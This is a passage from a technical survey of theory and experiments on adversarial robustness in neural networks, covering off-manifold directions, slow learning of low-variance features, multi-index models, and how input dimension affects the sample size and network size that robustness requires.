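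It also gives the dimension gap a smaller role than the paper's title suggests. For τ² = d/D, the ℓ₂ bound equals √(d/k)/c multiplied by √(D/g), a factor that also appears in Melamed and colleagues' result. As the perpendicular share of the directions rises from 50% to 90%, √(D/g) falls from 1.41 to 1.05, and it can fall only slightly further, towards 1.

The data do vary in the directions of the shifts. Inputs from the same cluster differ there only by noise, but different clusters have different shifts, so the shifts help to predict the label. They resemble the thousands of weak coordinates in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. If τ is zero, the bound is infinite and the mechanism disappears.

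The theorem's assumptions also require an unrealistically large d. The shifts must be long enough to stand out from the noise but short compared with the cluster centres. With the constants in the proof, both conditions hold only if d is above 70 million, even for two clusters.

### How much of the ℓ∞ result comes from the norm

The ℓ∞ bound goes to zero as the gap grows, but this is not necessarily worse than the ℓ₂ result, because a perturbation of fixed ℓ₂ length has a smaller largest entry when it covers more coordinates. If a perturbation has ℓ₂ length L and changes g coordinates equally, each changes by L/√g. Making g a hundred times larger cuts the ℓ∞ size by a factor of ten without changing the ℓ₂ length.

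For τ² = d/D, this accounts for the whole decline. The ℓ₂ bound levels off, while the ℓ∞ bound falls in proportion to √(log g/g). In Haldar and colleagues' simulations, the ℓ∞ size of on-manifold attacks also went to zero as D grew, although the bound in their theorem doesn't vanish. They attribute the drop to their random choice of M, which spreads the signal over all the coordinates.

An attacker with a fixed ℓ∞ limit still benefits from the extra coordinates. But a falling ℓ∞ threshold doesn't by itself show that a network has become more sensitive to perturbations of a given length.

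### Simulations with a growing number of coordinates

Haldar and colleagues simulated their model with d = 100, far below the theorem's range, and increased D. They trained two-layer networks with 2,000 hidden units on 1,000 points, then looked for the PGD attack strength that reduced accuracy to 10%. They ran the attack in the full space, within the data subspace, and perpendicular to that subspace.

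The ℓ₂ thresholds followed the predicted trends. As D grew, the threshold for perpendicular attacks fell, and unrestricted attacks moved increasingly in perpendicular directions. With D fixed at 2,000, the networks became more robust as d increased.

They then tried the remedies that Melamed and colleagues recommend. Making the starting weights 100 times smaller made the networks only slightly more robust to perpendicular attacks. Weight decay also helped only slightly, even though it was strong enough to shrink any starting weight that training did not otherwise change to less than 1% of its original size in 500 steps, at a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.1.

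The two groups' experiments are compatible because they used different data. Melamed and colleagues' data had no perpendicular component, so shrinking the leftover weights removed most of the sensitivity. Haldar and colleagues' data had shifts that training could learn, so the sensitivity returned. Which explanation better fits photographs depends on whether their perpendicular components carry information about the label.

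### Directions that training reaches slowly

A later paper from Haldar's group, *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024), gives an account that weakens their own objection. It starts from earlier experiments, which found that removing surplus dimensions with PCA before training doesn't make networks robust, even though it should if those dimensions make networks fragile.

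They redefine on-manifold directions as those with high variance and off-manifold directions as those with low variance. In their model, the two classes overlap in the high-variance directions, so a perfect classifier also needs the low-variance ones. Their example is distinguishing birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most cases, but a hummingbird's wings are shorter than a large insect's, so the classifier also has to check for a beak.

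Gradient descent learns low-variance directions slowly. The loss curves most sharply along high-variance directions, which limits the step size in every direction. For logistic regression and a two-layer network without ReLUs, the number of steps needed in the low-variance directions provably grows with the square of the ratio of the two standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 100 times as large in one direction as in another, the low-variance direction can take about 10,000 times as many steps. The loss can already be small during these steps, so training looks finished.

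If this also happens in ReLU networks, ordinary training stops long before the low-variance weights reach their limit. An argument that random starting weights vanish at convergence is then barely relevant to the networks people use.

The experiments seem to strongly support this. After 4,000 passes over CIFAR-10 with standard training, a network reached about 60% accuracy under PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, compared with the 46% that Mądry and colleagues got with adversarial training. On MNIST, 1,000 passes with an optimiser that takes larger steps in flat directions gave about 80% at a radius of 0.3. Networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the hidden responses during training, showed no such improvement.

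These robustness figures are doubtful because they come from PGD alone. After very long training, a network can be so confident in its predictions that the loss gradient, which PGD follows, rounds to zero. PGD then fails even if a small adversarial perturbation exists. Testing with attacks that don't depend on the loss gradient would be much more convincing.

### Grey borders around digits

Haldar and colleagues changed the dimension gap on real images by adding a grey border to MNIST digits. A border three pixels wide enlarges each image from 28 × 28 to 34 × 34, or from 784 coordinates to 1,156. The border adds no information and leaves the distances between images unchanged. They trained a small convolutional network on each size, with 30 repetitions.

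As the border grew, the ℓ₂ perturbation needed to fool the network shrank, then levelled off. Robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks also fell, and it did the same on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images.

Both theories are consistent with the levelling off but not with a sizeable fall in the ℓ₂ threshold. When D rises from 784 to 1,156, the factor √(D/g) falls by less than 1% if d = 38, the local PCA estimate for MNIST, and by about 4% if d = 153, the number of directions that account for 95% of the variance.

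The border is also a poor test of Haldar and colleagues' mechanism, because it is identical in every image and so adds no shift that differs between clusters. It is closer to Melamed and colleagues' setting. The network's responses to the middle of the border are the same for every image, so at each training step the data can change the weights attached to those responses in only one direction. In all other directions, the weights keep their random starting values.

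Padding changes the network as well as the data. In this design, the first fully connected layer has 1,568 inputs for the original digits and 2,048 for the padded ones. A fixed ℓ∞ limit also allows a perturbation that is 21% longer in ℓ₂ norm on the larger image, although the digits are no further apart, so the ℓ₂ comparison is fairer here.

### Photographs at higher resolution

Haldar and colleagues also trained ResNet18 networks to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at three resolutions. The number of coordinates grew 25-fold, but the estimates of intrinsic dimension barely changed:

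| Image width in pixels | Coordinates | Local PCA | Maximum likelihood | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12,288 | 12 | 20.88 | 28.93 |
| 128 | 49,152 | 12 | 21.87 | 30.08 |
| 320 | 307,200 | 12 | 22.75 | 31.27 |

All the networks reached about 99% accuracy on unaltered images. Under ℓ∞ attacks of up to 16/255, the networks for larger images were less robust.

The ℓ∞ comparison is fair here because enlarging two photographs from 64 to 320 pixels per side increases both the ℓ₂ distance between them and the ℓ₂ length of the perturbation that a fixed ℓ∞ limit allows by a factor of about five. A classifier that first shrank every photograph to 64 pixels per side would therefore be about equally robust at every resolution. The real networks did worse, so they must have used the extra pixels in a fragile way.

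In a larger study, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained 192 networks on three image datasets at widths from 64 to 400 pixels. They recorded the distortion at which an attack made a network misclassify 90% of the images it had previously classified correctly. For a standard ResNet-50 on food photographs, the two ways of measuring distortion gave opposite trends. As the width rose from 64 to 400, the typical change per pixel fell from 0.94 to 0.33 on the 0-to-255 scale, but the total ℓ₂ length of the change rose from 0.41 to 0.91 on the 0-to-1 scale. The total rose because the larger images have 39 times as many coordinates. If the classifier had ignored the extra detail in the larger images, fooling it would have taken a length of about 2.5.

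The total length rose for all 16 food networks, including the adversarially trained ones. Results were mixed when networks had to identify which of ten image generators had made a picture. On that task, the length for a standard ResNet-50 fell from 0.29 to 0.16. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that resolution matters more when a task relies on weak cues. This fits an alternative to the dimension gap explanation, that larger images contain more non-robust features. Shrinking a photograph removes fine textures that a network trained on the larger version can learn.

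Higher resolution also makes the first layers of a convolutional network respond to finer detail, because a filter of fixed size covers a smaller part of the scene. Neither study separates this effect from that of having more coordinates. One could do so by shrinking photographs to 64 pixels and enlarging them again before training, which would add coordinates without adding detail.

The study does provide evidence against an older geometric explanation. Several theorems show that adversarial examples are unavoidable for any classifier in high dimensions if each class spreads widely over the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume that each class occupies and found that it shrinks at least exponentially as the number of coordinates grows. With their estimates, one of the best-known of these theorems gives a negative lower bound on the attacker's success,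 so it does not show that adversarial examples are unavoidable for these data.

### Why training on perturbed inputs should help

Haldar and colleagues extend the dimension gap to adversarial training, which they argue resembles standard training on perturbed inputs. The points within a distance ε of the data form a neighbourhood with the full D dimensions, even if the data lie on a lower-dimensional manifold. The perturbed data therefore have no dimension gap, which leaves no off-manifold directions to attack. They add that filling a high-dimensional space takes many examples, which could be why adversarial training needs more data.

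They present this as a motivation and don't prove it. Their later paper gives a version based on learning speed, in which perturbations increase the variance in the low-variance directions, so gradient descent learns the right weights there sooner. They don't prove that version for adversarial training either.

Making the data full-dimensional can be at most part of the reason, because random noise would do that too. Compared with random noise, an adversarial perturbation has far more of its length in the direction where the network is most sensitive.

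A short calculation shows what this does to the leftover weights in Melamed and colleagues' network. Suppose the trainer uses a one-step ℓ₂ attack that is too short to switch any unit on or off. For an input x, let ∇f be the gradient of the score with respect to the input, and let G be its perpendicular part, which is the sum of vⱼpⱼ over the active units. The attack adds −εy∇f/‖∇f‖ to x, so the perturbed input has a perpendicular part of −εyG/‖∇f‖. Putting this into the update rule changes pⱼ for each active unit by

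−η · ℓ′ · ε · vⱼ · G / ‖∇f‖

For small η, the sum of the squared lengths of all the pⱼ therefore changes by about

−2η · ℓ′ · ε · ‖G‖² / ‖∇f‖

This is never positive. Standard training does not change the random weights, whereas adversarial training shrinks them whenever G is nonzero, which is exactly when an attacker could use them at x.

The calculation doesn't show that the weights shrink far enough. Once the network classifies the perturbed inputs confidently, ℓ′ is close to zero and the weights almost stop shrinking. Longer attacks switch units on and off, which changes G during the attack. In Haldar and colleagues' model, the inputs also counteract the shrinking, because each one contains the shift of its cluster and keeps pushing the network to use it.

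There still seems to be no general proof of the neighbourhood argument. The closest result is Li and Li's proof that adversarial training leads a two-layer network to a robust solution. But both kinds of feature in their patches lie in directions in which the data vary, so the theorem does not cover weights that standard training leaves unchanged.

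## Robust prediction from standard features when few directions matter

*Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu, 2025) describes a setting in which standard training finds the right hidden weights and adversarial training only has to adjust the output layer. Most of the accounts so far imply instead that adversarial training has to change the hidden weights, by removing dense mixtures, strengthening neglected features or shrinking leftover random components.

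### Targets that depend on a few directions

Their problem is regression, in which the network predicts a number y rather than a class. The input x has d coordinates, and the average value of y for a given input is

g(u₁·x, …, u_k·x)

The vectors u₁, …, u_k are perpendicular and have length 1, k is much smaller than d, and g can be any function of k numbers. Statisticians call this a multi-index model, or a single-index model if k = 1. For example, y might be the square of one weighted sum of 10,000 measurements.

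The low dimension here is a property of the target rather than the inputs, so it differs from the dimension gap. In the main examples, x follows a standard normal distribution, so the inputs vary equally in all d directions and there is no off-manifold direction to attack. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Javanmard and Mehrabi, in which the inputs lie on a low-dimensional manifold of known structure.

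They measure robustness by the robust risk, the average squared error under the worst perturbation:

AR(f) = the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of (f(x + δ) − y)² ]

The radius ε stays fixed as d grows, even though a typical input has length √d. A perturbation of length ε along u₁ changes u₁·x by ε, and u₁·x is typically around 1 in size for any d, so an attack of radius 1 is already strong.

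### Why averaging over the other directions never hurts

Theorem 1 shows that some predictor that depends only on u₁·x, …, u_k·x is at least as robust as any other. Write the input as (s, t), where s holds its k relevant coordinates and t holds the other d − k. The theorem assumes that t is independent of s and y together. For any predictor f, let h(s) be the average of f(s, t) over t. The proof shows that h has no higher robust risk than f. Slightly rearranged, it runs as follows:

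1. Weaken the attacker of f, who may now change only s and must choose the change δ without seeing t. The risk cannot rise.
2. Hold s, y and δ fixed and average the squared error over t. By the usual split of squared error into bias and variance, the result is (h(s + δ) − y)² plus the variance of f(s + δ, t) over t.
3. Drop the variance, which is never negative. What remains is the squared error of h at s + δ.
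4. Let the weakened attacker pick the δ that is worst for h. The robust risk of f is therefore at least that of h against attacks on s. Attacks on t have no effect on h, so this is the full robust risk of h.

In step 2, the attacker has moved s to s + δ, but t still has the distribution that goes with the original s and y. The average over t can therefore equal h(s + δ) only if that distribution doesn't depend on s or y. Step 4 uses the ℓ₂ norm because, in that norm, the part of a perturbation along the relevant directions is never longer than the whole perturbation.

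The theorem does not imply that the best standard predictor is robust. Only the directions are the same, and the function of them may have to change. Take the single-index target y = u·x with normal inputs and consider predictors of the form c(u·x), with c between 0 and 1. The robust risk is

(1 − c)² + 1.6εc(1 − c) + ε²c²

For ε up to about 0.8, the standard choice c = 1 is also the most robust. At ε = 1, the best choice is c = ½, with a risk of 0.90. Above about ε = 1.25, the best choice is c = 0, which ignores the input.

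### Correlated inputs and ℓ∞ attacks

An appendix to the paper shows that the theorem can fail without independence or with ℓ∞ attacks. Redundant measurements can cause the first failure. Suppose y equals the first of 100 coordinates, and the other 99 are copies of it with added noise of standard deviation 0.1. The target depends on one direction, and the copies don't improve standard prediction because the first coordinate alone predicts y exactly. At ε = 1, the best linear predictor that uses only the first coordinate has a robust risk of 0.90. The average of all 100 coordinates has a robust risk of about 0.012, because an ℓ₂ attacker can shift it by only 0.1.

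The appendix uses a general correlated normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ and the target u·x. The most robust linear predictor then has weights of the form

(Σ + λI)⁻¹Σu

where λ is positive, and these point away from u unless u is an eigenvector of Σ. The appendix leaves out a condition on the radius. Because the target has no noise, any departure from u adds error of its own, and for small enough ε the best weights are still exactly u.

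For ℓ∞ attacks, the problem is again many tiny weights. Suppose the inputs are 101 independent normal coordinates, and u has a first entry of 0.8 and 100 entries of 0.06, which gives it length 1. An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2 can shift u·x by 0.2 × 6.8 = 1.36. With a shift that large, no multiple of u·x has a lower robust risk than always predicting zero, which has a risk of 1. The predictor 0.8x₁ drops the 100 small entries and has a risk of 0.54. The proof fails at step 4 because, to shift u·x by 1.36 with a perturbation along u, the attacker would have to change the first coordinate by 1.09, more than five times the limit.

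### Finding the directions, then training the output layer

The theorem suggests a training method with two stages, each with its own samples:

1. Use standard training to find hidden weight vectors that lie close to the relevant directions or combinations of them.
2. Freeze these vectors, give each hidden unit a random threshold, and train only the output weights on adversarial examples.

The random thresholds let the output layer build a wide range of functions of the k relevant coordinates. Suppose y = x₁ + sin(10x₂). The sine term can go from −1 to 1 when x₂ changes by 0.31, so an attacker with a radius of 0.5 can set it to any value in that range. The output layer can keep the x₁ term and flatten the sine term, provided the hidden units respond to both coordinates. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues note more generally that the k relevant features may be robust or non-robust, and that adversarial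 training of the output layer selects the robust ones if there are any.

The first stage must therefore cover every combination of the relevant directions, not just the most useful one for standard prediction. Formally, for every unit vector in their span, at least a share αζ^((k−1)/2) of the hidden vectors must have a dot product with it of at least 1 − ζ. With k = 2 and ζ = 0.01, a hidden vector meets this threshold if it is within about 8 degrees of the given direction. If the hidden vectors were spread evenly around the circle, 4.5% of them would be that close to any given direction, which corresponds to α = 0.45.

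How standard training finds the directions depends on the target. For a single-index target with direction u and normal inputs, the average of y·x points along u, because the components perpendicular to u average to zero. An early gradient step contains this average, so the hidden weights turn towards u. This works for a ReLU target but not for a quadratic one such as (u·x)² − 1, for which the average is zero. The direction then appears only in averages of y times a product of two coordinates.

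For targets with several directions, the paper adapts an earlier method that removes the constant and linear parts of y and then takes a single gradient step. Each hidden vector then points approximately along H times the relevant part of its random starting vector, where H is the matrix of average second derivatives of g. Because the starting vectors are random, the hidden vectors spread over all k directions if H has no zero eigenvalue. The step also includes enough weight decay to erase the starting weights. This removes the random leftovers that Melamed and colleagues blame for off-manifold attacks, but people don't usually train networks this way.

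### How many samples each stage needs

Finding the direction of a single-index polynomial takes on the order of d samples, up to logarithmic factors, while the one-step method for several directions takes on the order of d². With d = 10,000, that is ten thousand samples versus a hundred million, ignoring constants.

The number of samples needed for the second stage doesn't grow with d. Each hidden vector has length 1, so an attacker can change a unit's input by at most ε, however many coordinates the data have. Without an attack, the unit's input is around 1 in size for every d. The trainer chooses only the output weights, whose total size is limited, and the number of units needed doesn't depend on d. The number of samples needed to choose the weights reliably therefore depends on k, ε and the desired accuracy. This is the basis for the paper's claim that robust learning is statistically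 as easy as standard learning.

The second stage can still need many samples. To come within a tolerance of the best polynomial predictor at a fixed radius, it needs samples in proportion to 1/tolerance², and for general smooth functions the exponent is much larger. With k = 2, a radius of 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the bound is about 10¹² samples even in the most favourable case, ignoring constants and logarithms. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues expect that a closer analysis could improve this. They also leave open how to solve the second stage efficiently. The robust loss is convex in the output weights, but finding the worst perturbation of each input is not a convex problem. Projecting the inputs onto the directions found in stage one reduces that search from d dimensions to k.

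Later work has reduced the number of samples the first stage needs. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues asked whether gradient training could learn multi-index polynomials with as few samples as single-index ones. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can for a broad class of them, with close to d samples. Training takes many gradient steps instead of one, and each step strengthens the relevant directions relative to the noise. Stopping too early leaves the noise in place, while training too long makes every unit align with the strongest direction, so the others are lost. The result excludes targets in which the network must learn some directions before it can detect others.

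Some targets are harder to learn even when they depend on only one direction u. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) gives a gradient-based method that needs on the order of d^(s/2) samples, or d if that is larger. Here s is the lowest degree of a polynomial in u·x that correlates with some transformation of the target. Polynomial targets have s of at most 2, but for a target with s = 4 the method needs on the order of d² samples. This sample requirement applies to both standard and robust learning.

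### Experiments with known and unknown directions

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues tested the method on single-index data with d = 100 normal coordinates, using a two-layer ReLU network with 100 hidden units and an ℓ₂ radius of 1. The targets were ReLU(u·x), tanh(u·x) and the quadratic ((u·x)² − 1)/√2. Every training step used a fresh batch of 300 samples, or 500 for the quadratic when the direction was unknown, so the network could not overfit to a fixed training set.

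The first set of runs compared adversarial training of the whole network from random weights with two alternatives that started every hidden vector at the true direction u. One alternative froze the hidden vectors, and the other kept training them adversarially. In the second set, the hidden vectors started from the result of standard training instead of from u. In both sets, starting at or near u gave a considerably lower robust risk than starting from random weights.

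One likely reason is that random hidden vectors are a poor place to start adversarial training. If a hidden unit starts with a random vector of length 1 in 100 dimensions, that vector typically has a dot product of about 0.1 with u. An attacker can change the unit's input by 1, ten times the useful signal. Early on, the easiest way to reduce the robust loss is to shrink the output weights, which also shrinks the gradients that would turn the hidden vectors towards u. Ngnawé and colleagues saw something similar in image networks, where a fixed perturbation radius delayed learning of the task.

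The comparison has some weaknesses. The curves count only adversarial training steps, so they leave out the standard training in the second set. The radius is also so large that a predictor that ignores the input is competitive. By direct calculation, the best constant prediction has a risk of about 0.34 for the ReLU target, 0.39 for tanh and 1 for the quadratic, whatever the attacker does. The vertical axes in Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues' plots for the known direction run from about 0.24 to 0.48, 0.32 to 0.44 and 0.85 to 1.05, respectively. The plots therefore compare predictors that are at best moderately better than a constant.

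The attack was probably too weak as well. It used the sign of the gradient, which suits an ℓ∞ limit. Under an ℓ₂ limit, repeated signed steps against a linear function converge to a perturbation whose entries all have the same magnitude. If the entries of u are random, this shifts u·x by only about 80% of the possible maximum.

The paper's test on real data used MNIST, ℓ∞ attacks and a small convolutional network. One version had 11 passes of adversarial training from random weights. The other had 10 passes of standard training followed by 10 of adversarial training, at roughly equal computational cost. Robust accuracy was as follows:

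| ℓ∞ radius | Adversarial training only | Standard, then adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 91% | 93.8% |
| 0.3 | 82% | 87.2% |
| 0.4 | 69% | 75.3% |

The gain is clear, as repeated runs differed by 2 percentage points or less. But the second stage retrained every layer, because no single layer of a convolutional network finds all the relevant directions. The test therefore supports starting with standard training but doesn't show whether the hidden layers can stay frozen. Part of the gain may also come from faster training. Mądry and colleagues reached 89.3% at a radius of 0.3 by training a different network adversarially from the start.

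### Why other models need the hidden weights to change

The disagreement with the other accounts is due less to regression than it may seem. The averaging step in the proof uses squared error, but a variant works for any loss, including classification error. The variant fixes t at a single value instead of averaging f(s, t) over t, which gives a predictor that depends only on s. If t is independent of s and y, the robust risk of f is at least the average risk of these predictors over t, so at least one of them must do as well as f.

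Independence explains the conflict with feature purification. Without noise, the label in Allen-Zhu and Li's model is the sign of Mw*·x, so it depends on a single direction, and their attacks are limited in ℓ₂ norm. Yet a classifier that uses only Mw*·x is far more fragile than the robust network, which measures every pattern separately. The other directions help because natural inputs are sparse, meaning that most of the pattern strengths z are zero. The part of x perpendicular to Mw* determines z up to an unknown multiple of w*, and only one multiple leaves most of the strengths at zero. The other directions can therefore be used to infer the relevant value, which lets a robust classifier discount the attack.

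The data of Tsipras and colleagues, with one robust coordinate and 10,000 weak ones, give a similar example. The probability of each label depends only on a weighted sum of the coordinates, with a weight of 2.94 on the robust coordinate and 0.06 on each weak one. A hidden layer that keeps only this sum is ideal for standard prediction, but the robust classifier needs the robust coordinate alone, which cannot be recovered from the sum.

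The cluster model satisfies the theorem's assumptions, but the first stage fails on it. With 100 perpendicular cluster centres and normal noise, the relevant directions are the 100 centres, and everything perpendicular to them is independent noise. As the theorem requires, there is a classifier that uses only those 100 directions and is robust to ℓ₂ attacks. But standard training of a ReLU network on two labels learns only two combinations of them, the sum of the positive centres and the sum of the negative centres. In the earlier example, a perturbation of length 10 makes the network's two hidden responses equal for inputs of either class, so no output layer can then tell the classes apart.

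The patch model has the same problem. Its relevant directions include both robust and non-robust features, so an output layer given both could select the robust ones. But Li and Li prove that standard training leaves the robust components near their small random starting values. Their attacks also use the ℓ∞ norm, but the choice of norm matters less in their model because each feature lies along a single coordinate.

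### Freezing the hidden layers of image networks

Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, effectively applied the two-stage method to large image networks. They adapted two transformer networks pretrained on ImageNet, ViT and Swin, to CIFAR-10 and to Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 categories. When the pretraining was standard and they adversarially trained only a new linear output layer, robust accuracy was below 5% on both datasets at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Adversarially training all the weights worked best from this starting point. CLIP, which had standard training on a much larger set of captioned images, was no more robust after the same treatment.

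The results reversed when the starting networks had been adversarially trained. Training only the output layer then gave an average robust accuracy of 42% for ViT and 46% for Swin across the two datasets, and on Caltech256 it beat every method that changed more of the network. Most of that robustness was already in the hidden layers. In one comparison, Hua and colleagues trained the output layer on unaltered images and still got 87% of the robust accuracy they got by training it adversarially.

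These results don't contradict the theorem, which covers neither ℓ∞ attacks nor correlated pixels. They also come from networks trained on one task and then transferred to another, so the standard features may have missed directions that matter for the new task. Depth makes robustness harder still, because a deep network can amplify a small perturbation many times before it reaches the output layer, whereas in the two-layer model a perturbation of length ε changes each hidden unit's input by at most ε.

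Two older studies also found that much of the robustness of image networks lies in layers before the output. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) retrained the last layers of adversarially trained CIFAR networks on unaltered images and found that the networks stayed robust. In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021), retraining only the first two modules of a robust CIFAR-10 network with standard training removed its robustness but barely changed its standard accuracy. Later modules mattered more in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, so which hidden layers need adversarial training seems to depend on the network and the data.

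## How dimension sets the samples and network size that robustness needs

Many theorems give the number of training examples or weights that a robust classifier needs as a formula in a dimension d. For CIFAR-10, d could be the number of coordinates in an image (3,072) or the number of directions in which the images vary (about 27, by maximum-likelihood estimate). The choice can change the result by a factor of more than 100, and a proof usually supports only one of the two.

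### When one example is enough for accuracy but not for robustness

The best-known result on samples comes from *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, a 2018 paper by Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues. Their inputs form two normally distributed classes:

x = yθ + σg

The label y is 1 or −1, θ is a vector of length √d that the learner doesn't know, and g is standard normal noise in every coordinate. Suppose every entry of θ is 1 or −1, with d = 3,072 and σ = 4. Each coordinate is then only weak evidence of the label, because its noise is four times as large as its signal.

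One example (x₁, y₁) gives a linear classifier with weights w = y₁x₁, which equal θ plus noise. On a new input, the signal contributes w·θ ≈ d = 3,072 to the score of the correct class, while the noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of σ‖w‖₂ ≈ 914. The classifier therefore gets about 1 new input in 2,000 wrong. The ratio of signal to noise is roughly √d/σ², so one example remains enough in higher dimensions as long as σ grows no faster than d^(1/4).

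An ℓ∞ attacker with radius ε lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁. Most of each weight is noise, so the weights average about 3.3 in absolute value instead of 1. At ε = 0.3 the attack removes nearly the whole signal, and the classifier is wrong on about half of the attacked inputs. A classifier with θ as its weights would lose only 30% of its signal and make almost no errors.

Averaging n examples reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√n. While the noise dominates, the attack removes about 0.8εσ/√n of the signal, so the learner needs more than about 0.64ε²σ² examples. If σ² grows in proportion to √d, the number needed grows in proportion to ε²√d. In the example, averaging four examples brings the robust error well below 1%.

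Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other learning method can do much better. When θ is random and n is below about ε²√d/log d, every method is wrong on nearly half of the attacked inputs on average. With so few samples, the entries of the learner's best guess of θ are smaller than ε, so the attacker can subtract that guess from the input and leave nothing the learner can use.

The √d term describes how the number of examples required grows with dimension, but it doesn't give the number itself. For d = 3,072, √d is about 55, and the factor ε² alone reduces that to about 5 at ε = 0.3. The requirement also depends on how the data is distributed. In a second model by the same group, every coordinate is exactly 1 or −1, so rounding the attacked coordinates undoes any change smaller than 1, and one example is again enough.

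The noise in the first model fills all d directions, so the ambient and intrinsic dimensions are equal. To separate them, suppose each pixel appears 25 times, as in an enlarged photograph. The input now has 76,800 coordinates, whose square root is 277. But the signal, the noise and the effect of the ℓ∞ attack all grow by the same factor of 25. The learner therefore needs no more examples than before, because the number it needs depends on how many coordinates are independent.

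Putting d = 27 into the formula for CIFAR-10 would be wrong for a different reason. The theorem lets the attacker change each independent coordinate by ε. Someone who can change all 3,072 pixels by ε can move an image by up to 55ε along a single intrinsic direction. The smaller dimension therefore comes with a stronger attacker. (In the multi-index results, only the first stage of training needs more samples as d grows.)

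### A smaller gap on larger digits

More input coordinates appear to help in one experiment on MNIST. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, trained convolutional networks on 1,000 digits with one-step attacks, using inputs of 196, 784 and 3,136 coordinates. Over ten runs, the gap between training and test accuracy was smaller with 3,136 coordinates than with 196.

This result doesn't contradict Schmidt and colleagues, because enlarging a digit adds no independent noise. It is also weak evidence that high dimension helps. Chu doesn't specify how the digits changed size or whether the accuracies are standard or robust. If the same digits were enlarged, the distances between them would grow, as with the enlarged photographs earlier, and an attack with a fixed ℓ₂ radius would be much weaker. The gap can also shrink because a network fits its training data less well.

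The theory in the same paper doesn't predict the result. Its bound depends on the distance between the training sample and the true distribution, which scales as N^(−1/n) for N examples with n coordinates. For N = 1,000, this factor rises only slightly, from 0.965 at 196 coordinates to 0.998 at 3,136, and it would have to fall to match the result.

### Fitting noisy labels smoothly takes more weights

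Robustness also depends on the size of the network. The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the largest change in its output per unit of ℓ₂ change in its input. If a classifier's score is 1 and L is 4, no perturbation shorter than 1/4 can bring the score to zero. A small L therefore guarantees robustness, as long as the scores are not small too.

Bubeck and Sellke's 2021 paper *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* shows that a small L requires many weights. If a model with p weights fits n noisy labels more closely than the true pattern would, then, up to constants and logarithms,

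L ≥ √(nd/p)

The argument counts functions. Suppose the inputs have length about 1 and spread evenly over d directions, as on a sphere.

1. Take one function with Lipschitz constant L. In high dimensions its values are nearly the same on almost all inputs, and they typically differ from their average by only about L/√d.
2. To fit the noise, these small variations must line up with n random label errors. The chance of this is about exp(−nd/L²).
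3. A model with p weights can represent about exp(p) noticeably different functions.
4. One of them is likely to fit the noise only if p is at least about nd/L². Solving for L gives the law.

The third step assumes that the weights have a reasonable size. Otherwise, a model with one weight of unlimited precision could represent infinitely many functions.

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images. Keeping L near 1 takes about p = nd weights:

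| Value of d | Weights needed, nd | Lower bound on L with 11 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 (coordinates) | 153.6 million | 3.7 |
| 27 (maximum likelihood) | 1.35 million | 0.35 |

A ResNet18 has about 11 million weights. The law would require a network of this size to be somewhat steep if d = 3,072, but would hardly restrict it if d = 27.

The dimension enters only in the first step, so the right value of d depends on how much a smooth function can vary over the data. If photographs filled a 27-dimensional sphere, the right value would be 27, and using d = 3,072 would overstate the requirement. An estimate of 27 from neighbour distances doesn't establish that 27 is the right value, because it describes only small neighbourhoods. A smooth function can vary far more from end to end of a long, thin surface than over a sphere of the same dimension, which weakens the bound further. Bubeck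 and Sellke do allow the data to form several clusters, if there are few of them relative to n.

With the smaller number, the law limits the slope only along the 27 directions in which the data vary. A network could satisfy it and still be very steep in the other 3,045, where the off-manifold attacks of Melamed and colleagues operate. The law is also a necessary condition, not a sufficient one, so having 154 million weights doesn't guarantee that a network is smooth. It applies only to label noise that the network fits, and CIFAR-10 has little label noise.

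### From the law to robust generalisation

A function can be smooth on its training data without being accurate on new inputs under attack. Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robust generalisation. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies this question for regression with squared loss.

Let σ² now be the variance of the label noise, e the training error on unperturbed inputs, and ρ the ℓ₂ radius of the attack. An attack changes the output by at most Lρ, so the robust training error is at most (√e + Lρ)². The robust test error is at least σ², because no function can predict the noise in new labels. The gap between test and training error is therefore at least

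σ² − (√e + Lρ)²

With σ² = 0.25, e = 0.09, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, this is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. So a function that fits noise smoothly must do worse under attack on new inputs than on its training data. Making the function smoother raises the guaranteed gap, because smoothness lowers the bound on training error but does not change the noise in the test labels.

Only a rich enough class of functions can produce such a gap, and the class of functions with Lipschitz constant L becomes richer as L grows. More and colleagues use this to bound L from below. Over the whole class, their bound is of order n^(1/d), which Wu, Huang and Zhang had already proved for fitting noisy labels without any attack. Neighbours among n points in d dimensions are about n^(−1/d) apart, so a function that gives them different noisy labels must have a slope of at least order n^(1/d).

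This bound gets weaker as d grows, whereas Bubeck and Sellke's gets stronger. This bound places no limit on the number of weights, and points in many dimensions are far enough apart for a smooth function to pass through all of them. For 50,000 images, n^(1/d) is about 1.5 when d = 27 and 1.004 when d = 3,072.

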